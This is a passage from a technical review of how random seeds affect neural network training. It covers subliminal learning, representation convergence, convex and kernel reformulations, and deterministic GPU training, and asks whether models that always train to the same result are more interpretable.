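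Fine-tuning also adds randomness. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which both the initial weights and the order of the data affected the results of fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable under small perturbations than randomly initialised ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

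Two experiments from 2026 give opposite impressions of how much the seed matters. The first, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of much thinner matrices, whose products are added to selected weight matrices. The seed set the order of the data and the initial values of one matrix in each pair. Changing the seed moved the average score by up to 7.7 points, more than any tested change to the data or recipe.

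In the second experiment, reported in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains for 500 steps on artificial sequences of interleaved brackets. For each of three seeds, they trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the brackets and one without. The brackets improved the average score on ten benchmarks by almost the same amount for every seed.

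| Experiment | Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| | Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| | Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| | Median length of reasoning (words) | 132 | 148 | 152 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Average benchmark gain (points) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| | Gain on a grammar test (points) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
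| | Change in loss when recalling a list of words (lower is better) | −0.073 | 0.014 | −0.040 |

The low score in the Greek experiment comes mostly from logic, which is averaged with mathematics and common sense. The lower logic score accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs. Logic scores can change this much without a general loss of ability. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

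The share of answers without the requested final line also varied widely, but the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek in all three runs and varied little in length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, but with only three runs of one configuration, the 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. One difference between recipes, of 6.9 points, remained convincing because it came from comparing 15 separately trained models.

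The bracket experiment also had results that did not repeat across seeds. The effects on grammar and on recalling a list of words both changed sign. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the benchmark gains to better retrieval of earlier text, but in the second run the gain was just as large even though recall did not improve. The three seeds are therefore stronger evidence for the gain than for this explanation.

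The Greek figures are the scores of single models, while the bracket figures are differences between two models, averaged over six checkpoints. The benchmark gain is also an average over ten tests, which hides some variation. On one reading test, the brackets lowered the score by 0.6 points with the first seed and raised it by 0.6 with the third.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They made a teacher model favor a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers came to favor the same animal. This happened mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

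A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Let w₀ be the starting weights of both models, and let the teacher's weights be w₀ + Δ after it acquires the trait, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

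η Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To first order, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student against the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly in the same direction.

In a simple example, the teacher and student are linear models with two weights, and both start at (0, 0). The teacher moves to (1, 0), which raises its output on the input (1, 0) from 0 to 1. This increase is the trait. The student then learns to match the teacher on the input (1, 1) only, where the teacher's output is 1. Gradient descent takes the student to (0.5, 0.5), so its output on (1, 0) rises to 0.5, although it never trained on that input. But a student that starts at (3, −1) already outputs 2 on (1, 1). Matching the teacher takes it to (2.5, −1.5), and its output on (1, 0) falls from 3 to 2.5, because the difference between the starting points affects the student's update more than the trait does.

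Subliminal learning therefore tests for a strict kind of sameness, closest to equal weights up to a parameter symmetry. Two pretraining runs could have equal accuracy and write similar text, yet the same change in their outputs could correspond to quite different changes in their weights. Reordering the teacher's hidden units would make no difference, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

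Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappears when fine-tuning changes all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) and depended heavily on the instructions that accompanied the examples. These results are consistent with the calculation, which guarantees the direction of the shift but not that the shift is large enough to change behaviour.

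*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits transfer to the student together, especially early in training, and become more distinct later. Subliminal learning is good evidence that a shared starting point can matter, but it is a poor general test of whether two models started from the same point.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if the networks have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input. If a vision model and a language model both encode dogs as closer to wolves than to teapots, their representations are alike in this respect. Huh and colleagues reported that such similarities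 increase with scale and suggested that models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, partly because larger models have wider representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, scores the overall match between two representations from 0 to 1. For two unrelated sets of random representations, each with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, the expected score is about 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions.

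Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched the other's, and recalculated the similarity each time. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. When the original score was the best match among many layers, they also took the best match after each shuffle. With this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared.

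Gröger and colleagues still found significant agreement between vision and language models about which inputs are close together, but not about the distances between neighbours. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10, although the distances differ. Agreement is measured as the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The share expected by chance among n inputs is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, and it doesn't depend on width.

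*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and overall measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Two models can also group inputs into the same neighbourhoods and still respond to them differently. The hypothesis could therefore be right about neighbourhoods even if two runs of the same language model with different seeds give different answers to individual questions.

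## Ways to make deep training more reproducible, and their cost

If a training objective is convex and has a single minimum, different seeds are guaranteed to lead to the same model, but making a deep network's objective convex usually limits what the network can learn. Other methods leave the objective non-convex and weaken the effect of the starting point, reduce the disagreement between runs, or fix the random choices so that a run can be repeated exactly.

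### Training only the last layer

The output of most networks is a linear function of the activities in the last hidden layer. If we freeze every layer before the output layer, these activities become fixed features φ(x) of the input x, and the prediction w·φ(x) is linear in the remaining weights w. The squared error is then convex in w, and adding a ridge penalty gives it exactly one minimum. The network can still reweight its existing features, but it can't learn new ones.

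The seed still matters if it determines the features. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) analyses a model that trains only the weights on P random features. Its behaviour depends on the features only through a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much the features of two inputs overlap. As P grows, random differences average out and the kernel approaches a fixed limit. The typical error in the kernel shrinks as 1/√P, so halving it takes four times as many features.

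Pretrained features are more useful than random ones. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) freeze language models with up to 8 billion parameters and train a small network on their internal features to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the final stage, only the small network's output weights change, which makes the problem a logistic regression. Their method used as little as 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that adjusts the language model itself.

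Two developers who start from the same frozen language model can therefore get the same small network if they agree on its hidden layer and add a ridge penalty. But if they pretrain their own language models with different seeds, they start with different features.

### Very wide networks

A network is almost linear in its weights if training hardly changes them. Let f₀(x) be the output at initialisation, g(x) the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, and Δ the change in the weights during training. If Δ is small,

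f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·Δ.

The squared error on training examples (x_i, y_i) then becomes

½ Σ (f₀(x_i) + g(x_i)·Δ − y_i)².

This is ordinary least squares with features g(x_i), so it is convex in Δ.

In the two-weight network, which predicts ab for the input 1, the linear approximation is better from (2, 0) than from (0.5, 0.5) because the weights change less in proportion to their size. At (2, 0), the slopes with respect to a and b are 0 and 2, so the linearised prediction is 2b. The linearised model reaches the target of 1 at (2, 0.5), while gradient flow on the real network ends at (2.06, 0.49). From (0.5, 0.5), the linearised model moves to (1.25, 1.25), where the real network would predict 1.56.

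Making a network wider has a similar effect, because many units contribute to the output and each needs to change only a little. Jacot and colleagues prove that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′) approaches a limit that does not depend on the seed and stays constant during training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) cites similar results for other architectures.

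Even in this limit, the final model can depend on the initialisation. Each gradient step changes Δ by a weighted sum of the vectors g(x_i), so it changes the prediction for x by a weighted sum of the values K(x, x_i). Training stops when the errors on all the training examples are zero, which determines the total change:

f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X)].

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) lists the values K(x, x_i), and f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. The term outside the brackets is the same for every seed. The term in brackets is zero on the training inputs but generally nonzero elsewhere.

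For example, suppose two networks are each trained until they exactly fit one example, with input x₁ and target 1. Let x be a new input, with K(x₁, x₁) = 1 and K(x, x₁) = 0.5. The first network starts by predicting zero everywhere and ends by predicting 0.5 for x. The second starts by predicting −0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x. Training raises its prediction for x₁ by 1.4 and therefore its prediction for x by half as much, from 0.6 to 1.3.

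Making a network wider removes the randomness from the kernel but not from the initial output, f₀. The kernel is like an average over many units, so random differences cancel. The initial output is like a sum of many random terms divided by the square root of their number, so its typical size stays the same. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random starts for each width. The spread of the trained functions was similar for both widths and close to the prediction for infinite width.

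A simple remedy is to subtract f₀(x) from the network's output, so that every run starts by predicting zero and the term in brackets disappears. A ridge penalty on Δ would not have the same effect, because it would pull each run towards its own starting point. We can also skip the network and calculate k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y directly, which is kernel ridge regression with a vanishingly small penalty.

The direct calculation requires a lot of memory and computation for large datasets. With 50,000 training images, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. With a million images it takes up 4 terabytes, and solving the equations by standard methods takes 8,000 times as much computation.

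The kernel limit also gives up most feature learning. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) cites an analysis showing that almost no hidden units move from their initial values to learn useful features, and experiments in which kernels did not fully account for the success of ordinary networks. Jacot and colleagues point out that many tiny changes in the hidden units can still add up to a large change in the output. But the features g(x) that determine how the network generalises stay as they were at initialisation.

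### Rewriting a ReLU network as a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen make the problem convex while still training a hidden layer. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with weight decay. Each unit is active on some training examples and outputs zero on the rest. For a fixed set of active examples, a unit's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights. A finite dataset allows only finitely many such sets.

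The convex problem assigns two vectors to each pattern i: u_i for units with a positive outgoing weight and v_i for units with a negative one. It minimises

½‖Σ D_iX(u_i − v_i) − y‖² + β Σ (‖u_i‖ + ‖v_i‖),

where X has the training inputs in its rows, D_i sets the rows of the inactive examples to zero, and β is the strength of the weight decay. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces the pattern to which it belongs.

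The penalty comes from ordinary weight decay. If a unit has incoming weights a and a positive outgoing weight b, it affects the network's output only through the product u = ba. Weight decay adds (β/2)(‖a‖² + b²) to the loss, which, for a given u, is smallest when ‖a‖ = b, where it equals β‖u‖. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the convex problem has the same lowest loss as the original network if the network has enough hidden units, and that n + 1 units are always enough for n training examples. They also show how to turn a solution of the convex problem into an optimal network.

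Convexity does not make the solution unique here. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, show that all solutions make the same predictions on the training data but may correspond to networks that are not reordered copies of each other. For example, take the training inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all with target 1, and let β = 0.1. Two optimal networks, each with two hidden units, compute

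0.93|x₁ + x₂| and 0.93|x₁ − x₂|.

Both models predict 0.93 on all four training inputs, and both have the lowest possible loss. On the new input (1, 1), one predicts 1.86 and the other predicts 0.

A tie-breaking rule solves this problem. Mishkin and Pilanci choose the convex problem's smallest-norm solution, which is always unique, and provide an algorithm for finding it. In the example, this solution is the average of the two functions and predicts 0.93 for (1, 1). The smallest-norm solution plays the same role in underdetermined linear regression.

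The main obstacle is the number of activity patterns. By the bound that Pilanci and Ergen use, 100 examples with three features have at most 9,902 patterns, but 1,000 examples with ten features can have about 5 × 10²¹. The computation grows polynomially with the number of examples when the number of features is fixed, but exponentially with the number of features, which Pilanci and Ergen note is unavoidable unless P = NP.

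In practice, researchers sample some of the patterns at random. Feng and Pilanci cite later proofs that under mild conditions sampling does not change the optimal solution, and that otherwise the difference is negligible. But two runs that sample different patterns solve different convex problems, and their predictions on new inputs may differ even if their losses are nearly equal.

Researchers have extended the method to other architectures. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives convex problems for two- and three-layer convolutional networks. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) trains approximate convex versions of deeper ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In a comparison on both datasets, they were at least as accurate as the original networks. Feng and Pilanci use the method with language models, but the convex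 part is still only a small network on top of frozen features.

### Convex convolutional networks

Another approach is to enlarge the set of allowed models until it becomes convex. Zhang, Liang and Wainwright (2016), in *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks*, do this for networks that apply the same filters to many patches of an image. Without a nonlinearity, the filter weights w_j and the output weights α_j affect the prediction only through the matrix

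A = Σ w_jα_jᵀ,

and the prediction is linear in A. With r filters, A has rank at most r, and matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set. The method limits the sum of A's singular values instead, which does give a convex set. To include nonlinear filters, it first replaces each patch with kernel features.

Zhang, Liang and Wainwright prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, the error on new examples approaches that of the best convolutional network of the original kind as the amount of data grows. The proof does not cover deeper networks, which they train one layer at a time, using each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. They report that their models outperformed ordinary convolutional networks of the same depth on CIFAR-10.

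Training one layer at a time could be pseudodeterministic even though no single convex objective covers the whole network. If each layer's problem has a unique solution and a fixed rule extracts the filters from the matrix A, every run passes the same inputs to the next layer. The rule is necessary because different sets of filters can give the same matrix. The drawback is that training never adjusts earlier layers to suit later ones.

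### Making training forget its start

Das and colleagues keep ordinary deep networks and ask which training recipes remove the influence of the initialisation. They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 different scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds at each scale. Their measure is

M = max A(σ) − min A(σ),

where A(σ) is the test accuracy at scale σ, averaged over the seeds.

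With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a small step size, average accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to 59% at the largest, even though the networks classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale. The table shows how the gap depended on the recipe. All these runs used batches of 128 images.

| Training recipe | Gap in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 passes over the data | 26.5 |
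| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 17.4 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Tuned SGD | 0.0 |

The tuned recipe combined a step size of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images. It reached 94.2% accuracy at both the smallest and largest initial scales, the only two that Das and colleagues tested with it. In this case, removing the influence of the initial scale did not reduce accuracy.

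Das and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay using T, the product of its strength λ and the sum of all the step sizes. In the two-weight network, gradient flow alone conserves the difference a² − b², while weight decay multiplies it by e^(−2T). In the table, T is about 0.94 for λ = 0.001, which would leave 15% of the difference, and about 4.7 for λ = 0.005, which would leave 0.008%. Without weight decay, the forgetting due to mini-batches depends on the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. For the smallest step size, this quantity was only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, so longer training hardly helped.

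Adam's separate step sizes break the conservation law faster than SGD does, but Das and colleagues caution that this does not always reduce the difference a² − b². Suppose an idealised adaptive method moves both weights at the same speed, whatever the size of their gradients. Starting from (2, 0), it keeps a − b equal to 2 and ends at about (2.41, 0.41). The difference has grown from 4 to 5.66, so this run still depends on where it started.

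Equal average accuracy does not show that runs found the same model. Das and colleagues average over seeds before comparing scales, so their measure omits differences between seeds. If the tuned networks follow the calibration rule that Jordan tested, two runs with 94.2% accuracy disagree on about 5.8% of test images. With batches of 16, the tuned recipe had a small gap between scales, but its accuracy at the smallest scale varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Das and colleagues attribute this to some seeds almost diverging during the first pass over the data.

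The scale is also only one property of the starting weights. In the two-weight network, weight decay removes the effect of the initial difference between a² and b², but the signs of the starting weights still determine which of two mirror-image solutions the network reaches. Van Name's regulariser made a small matrix classifier reproducible in a stricter sense, because different initialisations typically gave the same model up to symmetry.

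### Smooth activations

Even if many solutions remain, we may be able to make runs disagree less. One possible source of disagreement is the kink in the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. If a unit's input is 0.0001 in one run and −0.0001 in another, only the first run updates the unit's incoming weights. The smooth alternative log(1 + e^z) has slope 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which differs by only 0.00005 between those two inputs, so the two runs make almost the same update.

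Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with smooth activations were more reproducible than ReLU networks. Switching to a smooth activation adds little computation, but the network still has many solutions. A tanh network, for example, has a huge number of equivalent weight settings and may also have solutions that compute different functions.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Suppose each run's prediction equals a common mean plus an independent error with variance s². The average of k runs then has variance s²/k, so halving the typical difference between two ensembles takes four times as many networks. In the infinite-width limit, averaging also removes the effect of the initialisation, because the random initial outputs have mean zero.

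Majority votes help less when runs are more evenly split. If 70% of runs classify an image as a cat and the rest as a dog, two single runs disagree 42% of the time, while two ensembles of nine networks disagree 18% of the time. If runs split 50–50, the ensembles disagree half the time, as often as single runs. An ensemble of nine also takes nine times as much computation to train and use as a single network.

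Co-distillation trains several networks side by side, penalizes differences between their predictions, and keeps only one, which avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble. Anti-distillation keeps the ensemble but trains its members to make different errors, which cancel better when averaged. If two networks each have error variance s², their average has variance s²/2 when their errors are independent, but only s²/4 when the errors have a correlation of −0.5. Ahn and colleagues say both methods can make deployed models more reproducible. The researchers also mention constraints that steer training toward some solutions over others, but warn that these can reduce accuracy.

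### Warm starts

Runs also tend to agree more with a warm start, where they all start from the same trained or partly trained network. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues on image classifiers and by Chang and colleagues on refusals both fit this pattern.

A warm start saves computation if the shared network already exists. But that network came from one arbitrary seed, so the later runs agree partly because they all inherit the effects of that seed. Repeating the whole process with a new seed could still produce a different model.

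### Penalising instability

Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, change the loss to make training less sensitive to the seed. They add two penalties to the usual classification loss C:

C + λ_s|C − C_prev| + λ_v V.

C_prev is the loss from the previous pass over the data. V measures how much the score for the correct class varies among examples of that class in the same mini-batch. Across 20 seeds, the new loss reduced the standard deviation of a ResNet-14's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.14 to 0.08 points.

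The penalty on changes in C mostly adjusts the step size. Its gradient is the gradient of C multiplied by λ_s or −λ_s, so it makes steps larger when the loss is above its previous value and smaller when it is below. The penalty on V favours consistent scores within a class. Neither penalty compares two runs, so neither pushes different runs toward the same solution.

The result also measures only accuracy, not whether runs agree on individual images. If errors on different test images are independent, standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.08 points mean that exactly one of two runs is right on about 3.9% and 1.3% of images, respectively. This would be a large improvement, but measuring it requires comparing the runs image by image. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the penalty strengths by testing them on several seeds, which adds to the compute needed for training. The algorithm they describe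 chooses them by test accuracy, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

### Repeating one run exactly

Developers can also make training deterministic. They start by fixing the seed, but this is not enough if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ equals 0 because rounding loses the small number, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ equals 10⁻⁶ (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DASH*). A graphics processor has many units that work in parallel, and the fastest way to combine their results is to add each one as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on the order in which the units finish.

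Fixing the order can force some units to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 37.9% in the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients for a transformer's attention layers. They reduced the waiting by staggering the work. In the simplest version, each unit starts with its contribution to a different sum and then moves to the next, so no two units need to add to the same sum at once. This and a related schedule made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. If both maximums applied to the same case, throughput would rise from 62% to about 79% of the non-deterministic level. Making other operations in large-scale training deterministic generally causes little slowdown.

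Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it usually generates text with one program and updates the model with another. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same text, and the model trains on text that does not quite reflect its current behaviour. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order, so both programs get identical results even if they split the model across different numbers of processors.

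To be reproducible, text generation also needs batch invariance, meaning the result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the processor handles at the same time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a batch-invariant system that gave bit-identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model. A later version reduced the overhead and supported fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem that can be solved.

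*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic and batch-invariant routines throughout the training and use of a frontier language model. For example, the model's two attention routines divide the work differently but add numbers in the same order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced a standard matrix multiplication library because the library changes its method with batch size. The paper also covers RepDL, a system that controls rounding and the order of operations to get identical results on different machines.

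| What becomes exactly repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Backward pass of attention, before the improvements in *DASH* | Up to 37.9% of throughput |
| Text generation, first batch-invariant version | About 61.5% of throughput |
| Text generation, later version | About 34% |
| Matrix multiplication in a fixed order | About 20% of throughput |
| DeepSeek-V4's training and use | "Minimal" |

These figures cover different operations and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that much of the overhead comes from how programmers organise the computation rather than from determinism itself.

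Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, developed a method that records the random values the operating system supplies during one run and replays them in the next, so seeds don't have to be chosen in advance. To deal with variation from the hardware, it trains a model twice, looks for the operations that cause differences, replaces them and tries again. The method reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. Engineers at Huawei had told Chen and colleagues that they wanted to keep the randomness during testing, because it exposes more faults, but needed to be able to repeat a run after finding a fault.

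### Why exact repetition is not pseudodeterminism

Ahmed and colleagues point out that fixing the seed repeats the same random choices without reducing their influence on the result. If one seed takes the two-weight network to (1, 1) and another takes it to (−1, −1), deterministic training reproduces each solution exactly, but the result still depends on the seed.

Exact repetition would also reproduce the loss spikes of the two failed PolyPythias runs every time. Repetition helps with finding their cause and with auditing a training run, but it does not make the recipe more reliable.

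Using the same seed also doesn't make it safe to compare two recipes with a single run of each. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one bit of a starting weight was enough to produce a different classifier, and almost any change to a recipe alters the weights by more than that. A difference between the two trained models may therefore come from this sensitivity rather than from a lasting advantage of one recipe, so researchers still need to train each recipe with several seeds.

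## What the loss of reproducibility means for capable models

Van Name considers pseudodeterminism the most promising route to AI that is safe and inherently interpretable. Van Name argues that a model with a unique optimum contains no random information from its initialisation that people would have to interpret. It has the same symmetries as its training data. It also solves a well-posed problem, and theorems about such problems are easier to prove. Van Name concludes that the model should be easier to interpret and therefore safer.

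### Does a unique optimum remove the randomness?

When training has a unique optimum, the finished model contains no information from the seed. Even without one, the seed may not contribute much information. If a 32-bit seed fixes every random choice and the arithmetic is deterministic, a dataset can lead to at most 2³² different models, so the seed contributes at most 32 bits. But those bits influence billions of weights, and someone who sees only the finished weights can't easily separate their influence from that of the data.

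Chance also enters through the data. If a linear regression includes 1,000 features unrelated to the target, about 50 will still pass a standard 5% significance test. Retraining on the same data gives the same 50, so it would not expose the mistake. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also notes that variation in the training data can make a model's decisions arbitrary.

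The choices that people make before training also still affect the model. In the two-weight ridge regression with λ = 0.1, the training input is (1, 1), the target is 2, and the model predicts 0.95 from either feature alone. If we record the first feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, the input becomes (10, 1). The optimum is still unique, but the change of units shifts almost all of the prediction to the first feature. The model now predicts 1.98 from the first feature alone and 0.02 from the second.

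The symmetry theorem helps only if the data have an exact symmetry. A collection of photographs, for example, is symmetric under reflection only if it contains the mirror image of every photograph.

Van Name calls a problem well-posed if it has a unique solution. Mathematicians usually also require that a small change in the data change the solution only a little, which uniqueness does not guarantee. For example, with training inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), targets 2 and 1.9, and no penalty, the only solution is the weights (1, 1). If the second target is 2, the only solution is (2, 0). This small change would lead someone reading the weights to conclude that the second feature is irrelevant rather than as important as the first.

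### Does uniqueness make a model understandable?

Any trained network can be the unique optimum of an objective with a very simple form. If v is the list of its weights, the loss ‖w − v‖² is strongly convex and is minimized only at w = v. Training on this loss is pseudodeterministic, but the network is as opaque as before, because the objective now contains everything the seed contributed. So the argument works only if the objective is simple and free of hidden arbitrary choices. Van Name partly accepts this, noting that we can find global optima only for sufficiently easy objectives. But then the simplicity of the objective may explain why the model is interpretable, and uniqueness may add little.

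A natural objective can also have an optimum that is hard to interpret. Kernel ridge regression on 50,000 images has a unique solution with 50,000 coefficients for each class. Each coefficient multiplies the similarity between a new image and one training image, and it is hard to tell from the coefficients why the model mistakes a cat for a dog.

Even a unique model need not have a unique interpretation. Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its internal activity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many vectors can have equivalent effects in the same model. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two internal numbers, adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) to them has the same effect. Researchers can't determine from the output which of these directions the model "really"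 uses.

### The unique optimum of a bad objective

A model can be unique, easy to understand and still unsafe. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier finding that a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they considered cancerous. The ink was a good predictor in the training data.

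Suppose that half of all lesions are malignant, and that 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones look malignant. Doctors have marked 90% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones with ink, independently of how they look. Logistic regression then learns that a malignant-looking lesion without ink has a 31% chance of being malignant. In a clinic that does not use ink, the true figure is 80%. Because training is pseudodeterministic and 31% is the correct figure for the training data, every run makes the same mistake. An interpretable model would help in this case, because a doctor could see the large weight on ink and remove that feature.

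A single trained model may also behave randomly in use, because language models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fixed models on 876 harmful prompts with different sampling seeds and temperatures, which control how random the draws are. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the decision to refuse or comply changed between settings.

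Van Name accepts that pseudodeterministic models may perform worse, but argues that AI safety needs to give up performance for interpretability. Van Name expects that AI would have to be rebuilt from scratch, and is not sure that all of it would work. In the meantime, pseudodeterministic models could do narrow tasks or form the first few layers of a deep network. An interpretation of those layers would hold for every run, although the later layers would still vary.

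This reply is reasonable if the performance lost is small or the task is dangerous enough to justify it. But it assumes that pseudodeterminism makes models more interpretable. A direct test would compare how well people can predict the mistakes of two models of similar size and accuracy, only one of which is pseudodeterministic.

### Does capability require many optima?

The strongest language models are transformers, and Van Name has not managed to train transformers pseudodeterministically. This is evidence only about the methods found so far, and a single-optimum method that nobody has tried might do as well.

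Such a proof would have to show that finding a good model through an objective with a unique optimum takes too much computation unless we already have a good model. It could not rest on what a unique optimum can represent, since any network's weights v are the unique optimum of ‖w − v‖². For some search problems, finding the same answer every time is indeed harder than finding any answer. One example is producing a string that no short program can generate, but that task rules out predictable answers by definition, which training does not.

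For networks with one hidden layer, there is a way to get both a unique solution and learned features. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the network by the distribution m of its hidden units' weights instead of by a list of units. The output is an average over the units, so it is linear in m, and a convex loss of the output is therefore convex in m. The objective is

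F(m) + (σ²/2)H(m),

where F is the loss and H is an entropy penalty that discourages the units from clustering. H is strictly convex, so there is exactly one optimal distribution, and gradient descent with suitable added noise approaches it in the limit of infinitely many units and very small steps.

The distribution of units can be unique despite symmetry, because reordering the units leaves it unchanged. To compute |x|, for example, half the ReLU units can have an incoming weight of 1 and half a weight of −1, and it doesn't matter which units have which. Finite networks will still differ slightly. If a network had 1,000 units with weights drawn independently from this distribution and doubled the units' average output, its prediction for x = 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.03.

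Fixed kernels prevent most feature learning, but this method does not have to. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows that when the noise is low, the units still gather around several distinct features, even though the penalty favours spreading them out. However, the uniqueness result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the 2019 paper guarantees fast convergence only under conditions that strongly regularised problems satisfy.

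Recursive feature machines (RFMs) also learn features, and they are already competitive on some practical tasks. As Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) explain in *xRFM*, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a function f by kernel ridge regression to the transformed inputs Mx. In the first round, M is the identity matrix, so the inputs are unchanged.
2. Average ∇f∇fᵀ over the training inputs, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to its input. Raise the resulting matrix to a power such as ½ and use it as the new M.

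If f is 3x₁, its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. The new M multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 0, so the next fit ignores x₂. The method usually takes at most ten rounds. Each ridge fit has one solution and M always starts at the same value, so for fixed settings every run returns the same model, apart from rounding. This repeatability comes from the procedure, as it does when least squares starts from zero, and does not show that any objective has a single optimum.

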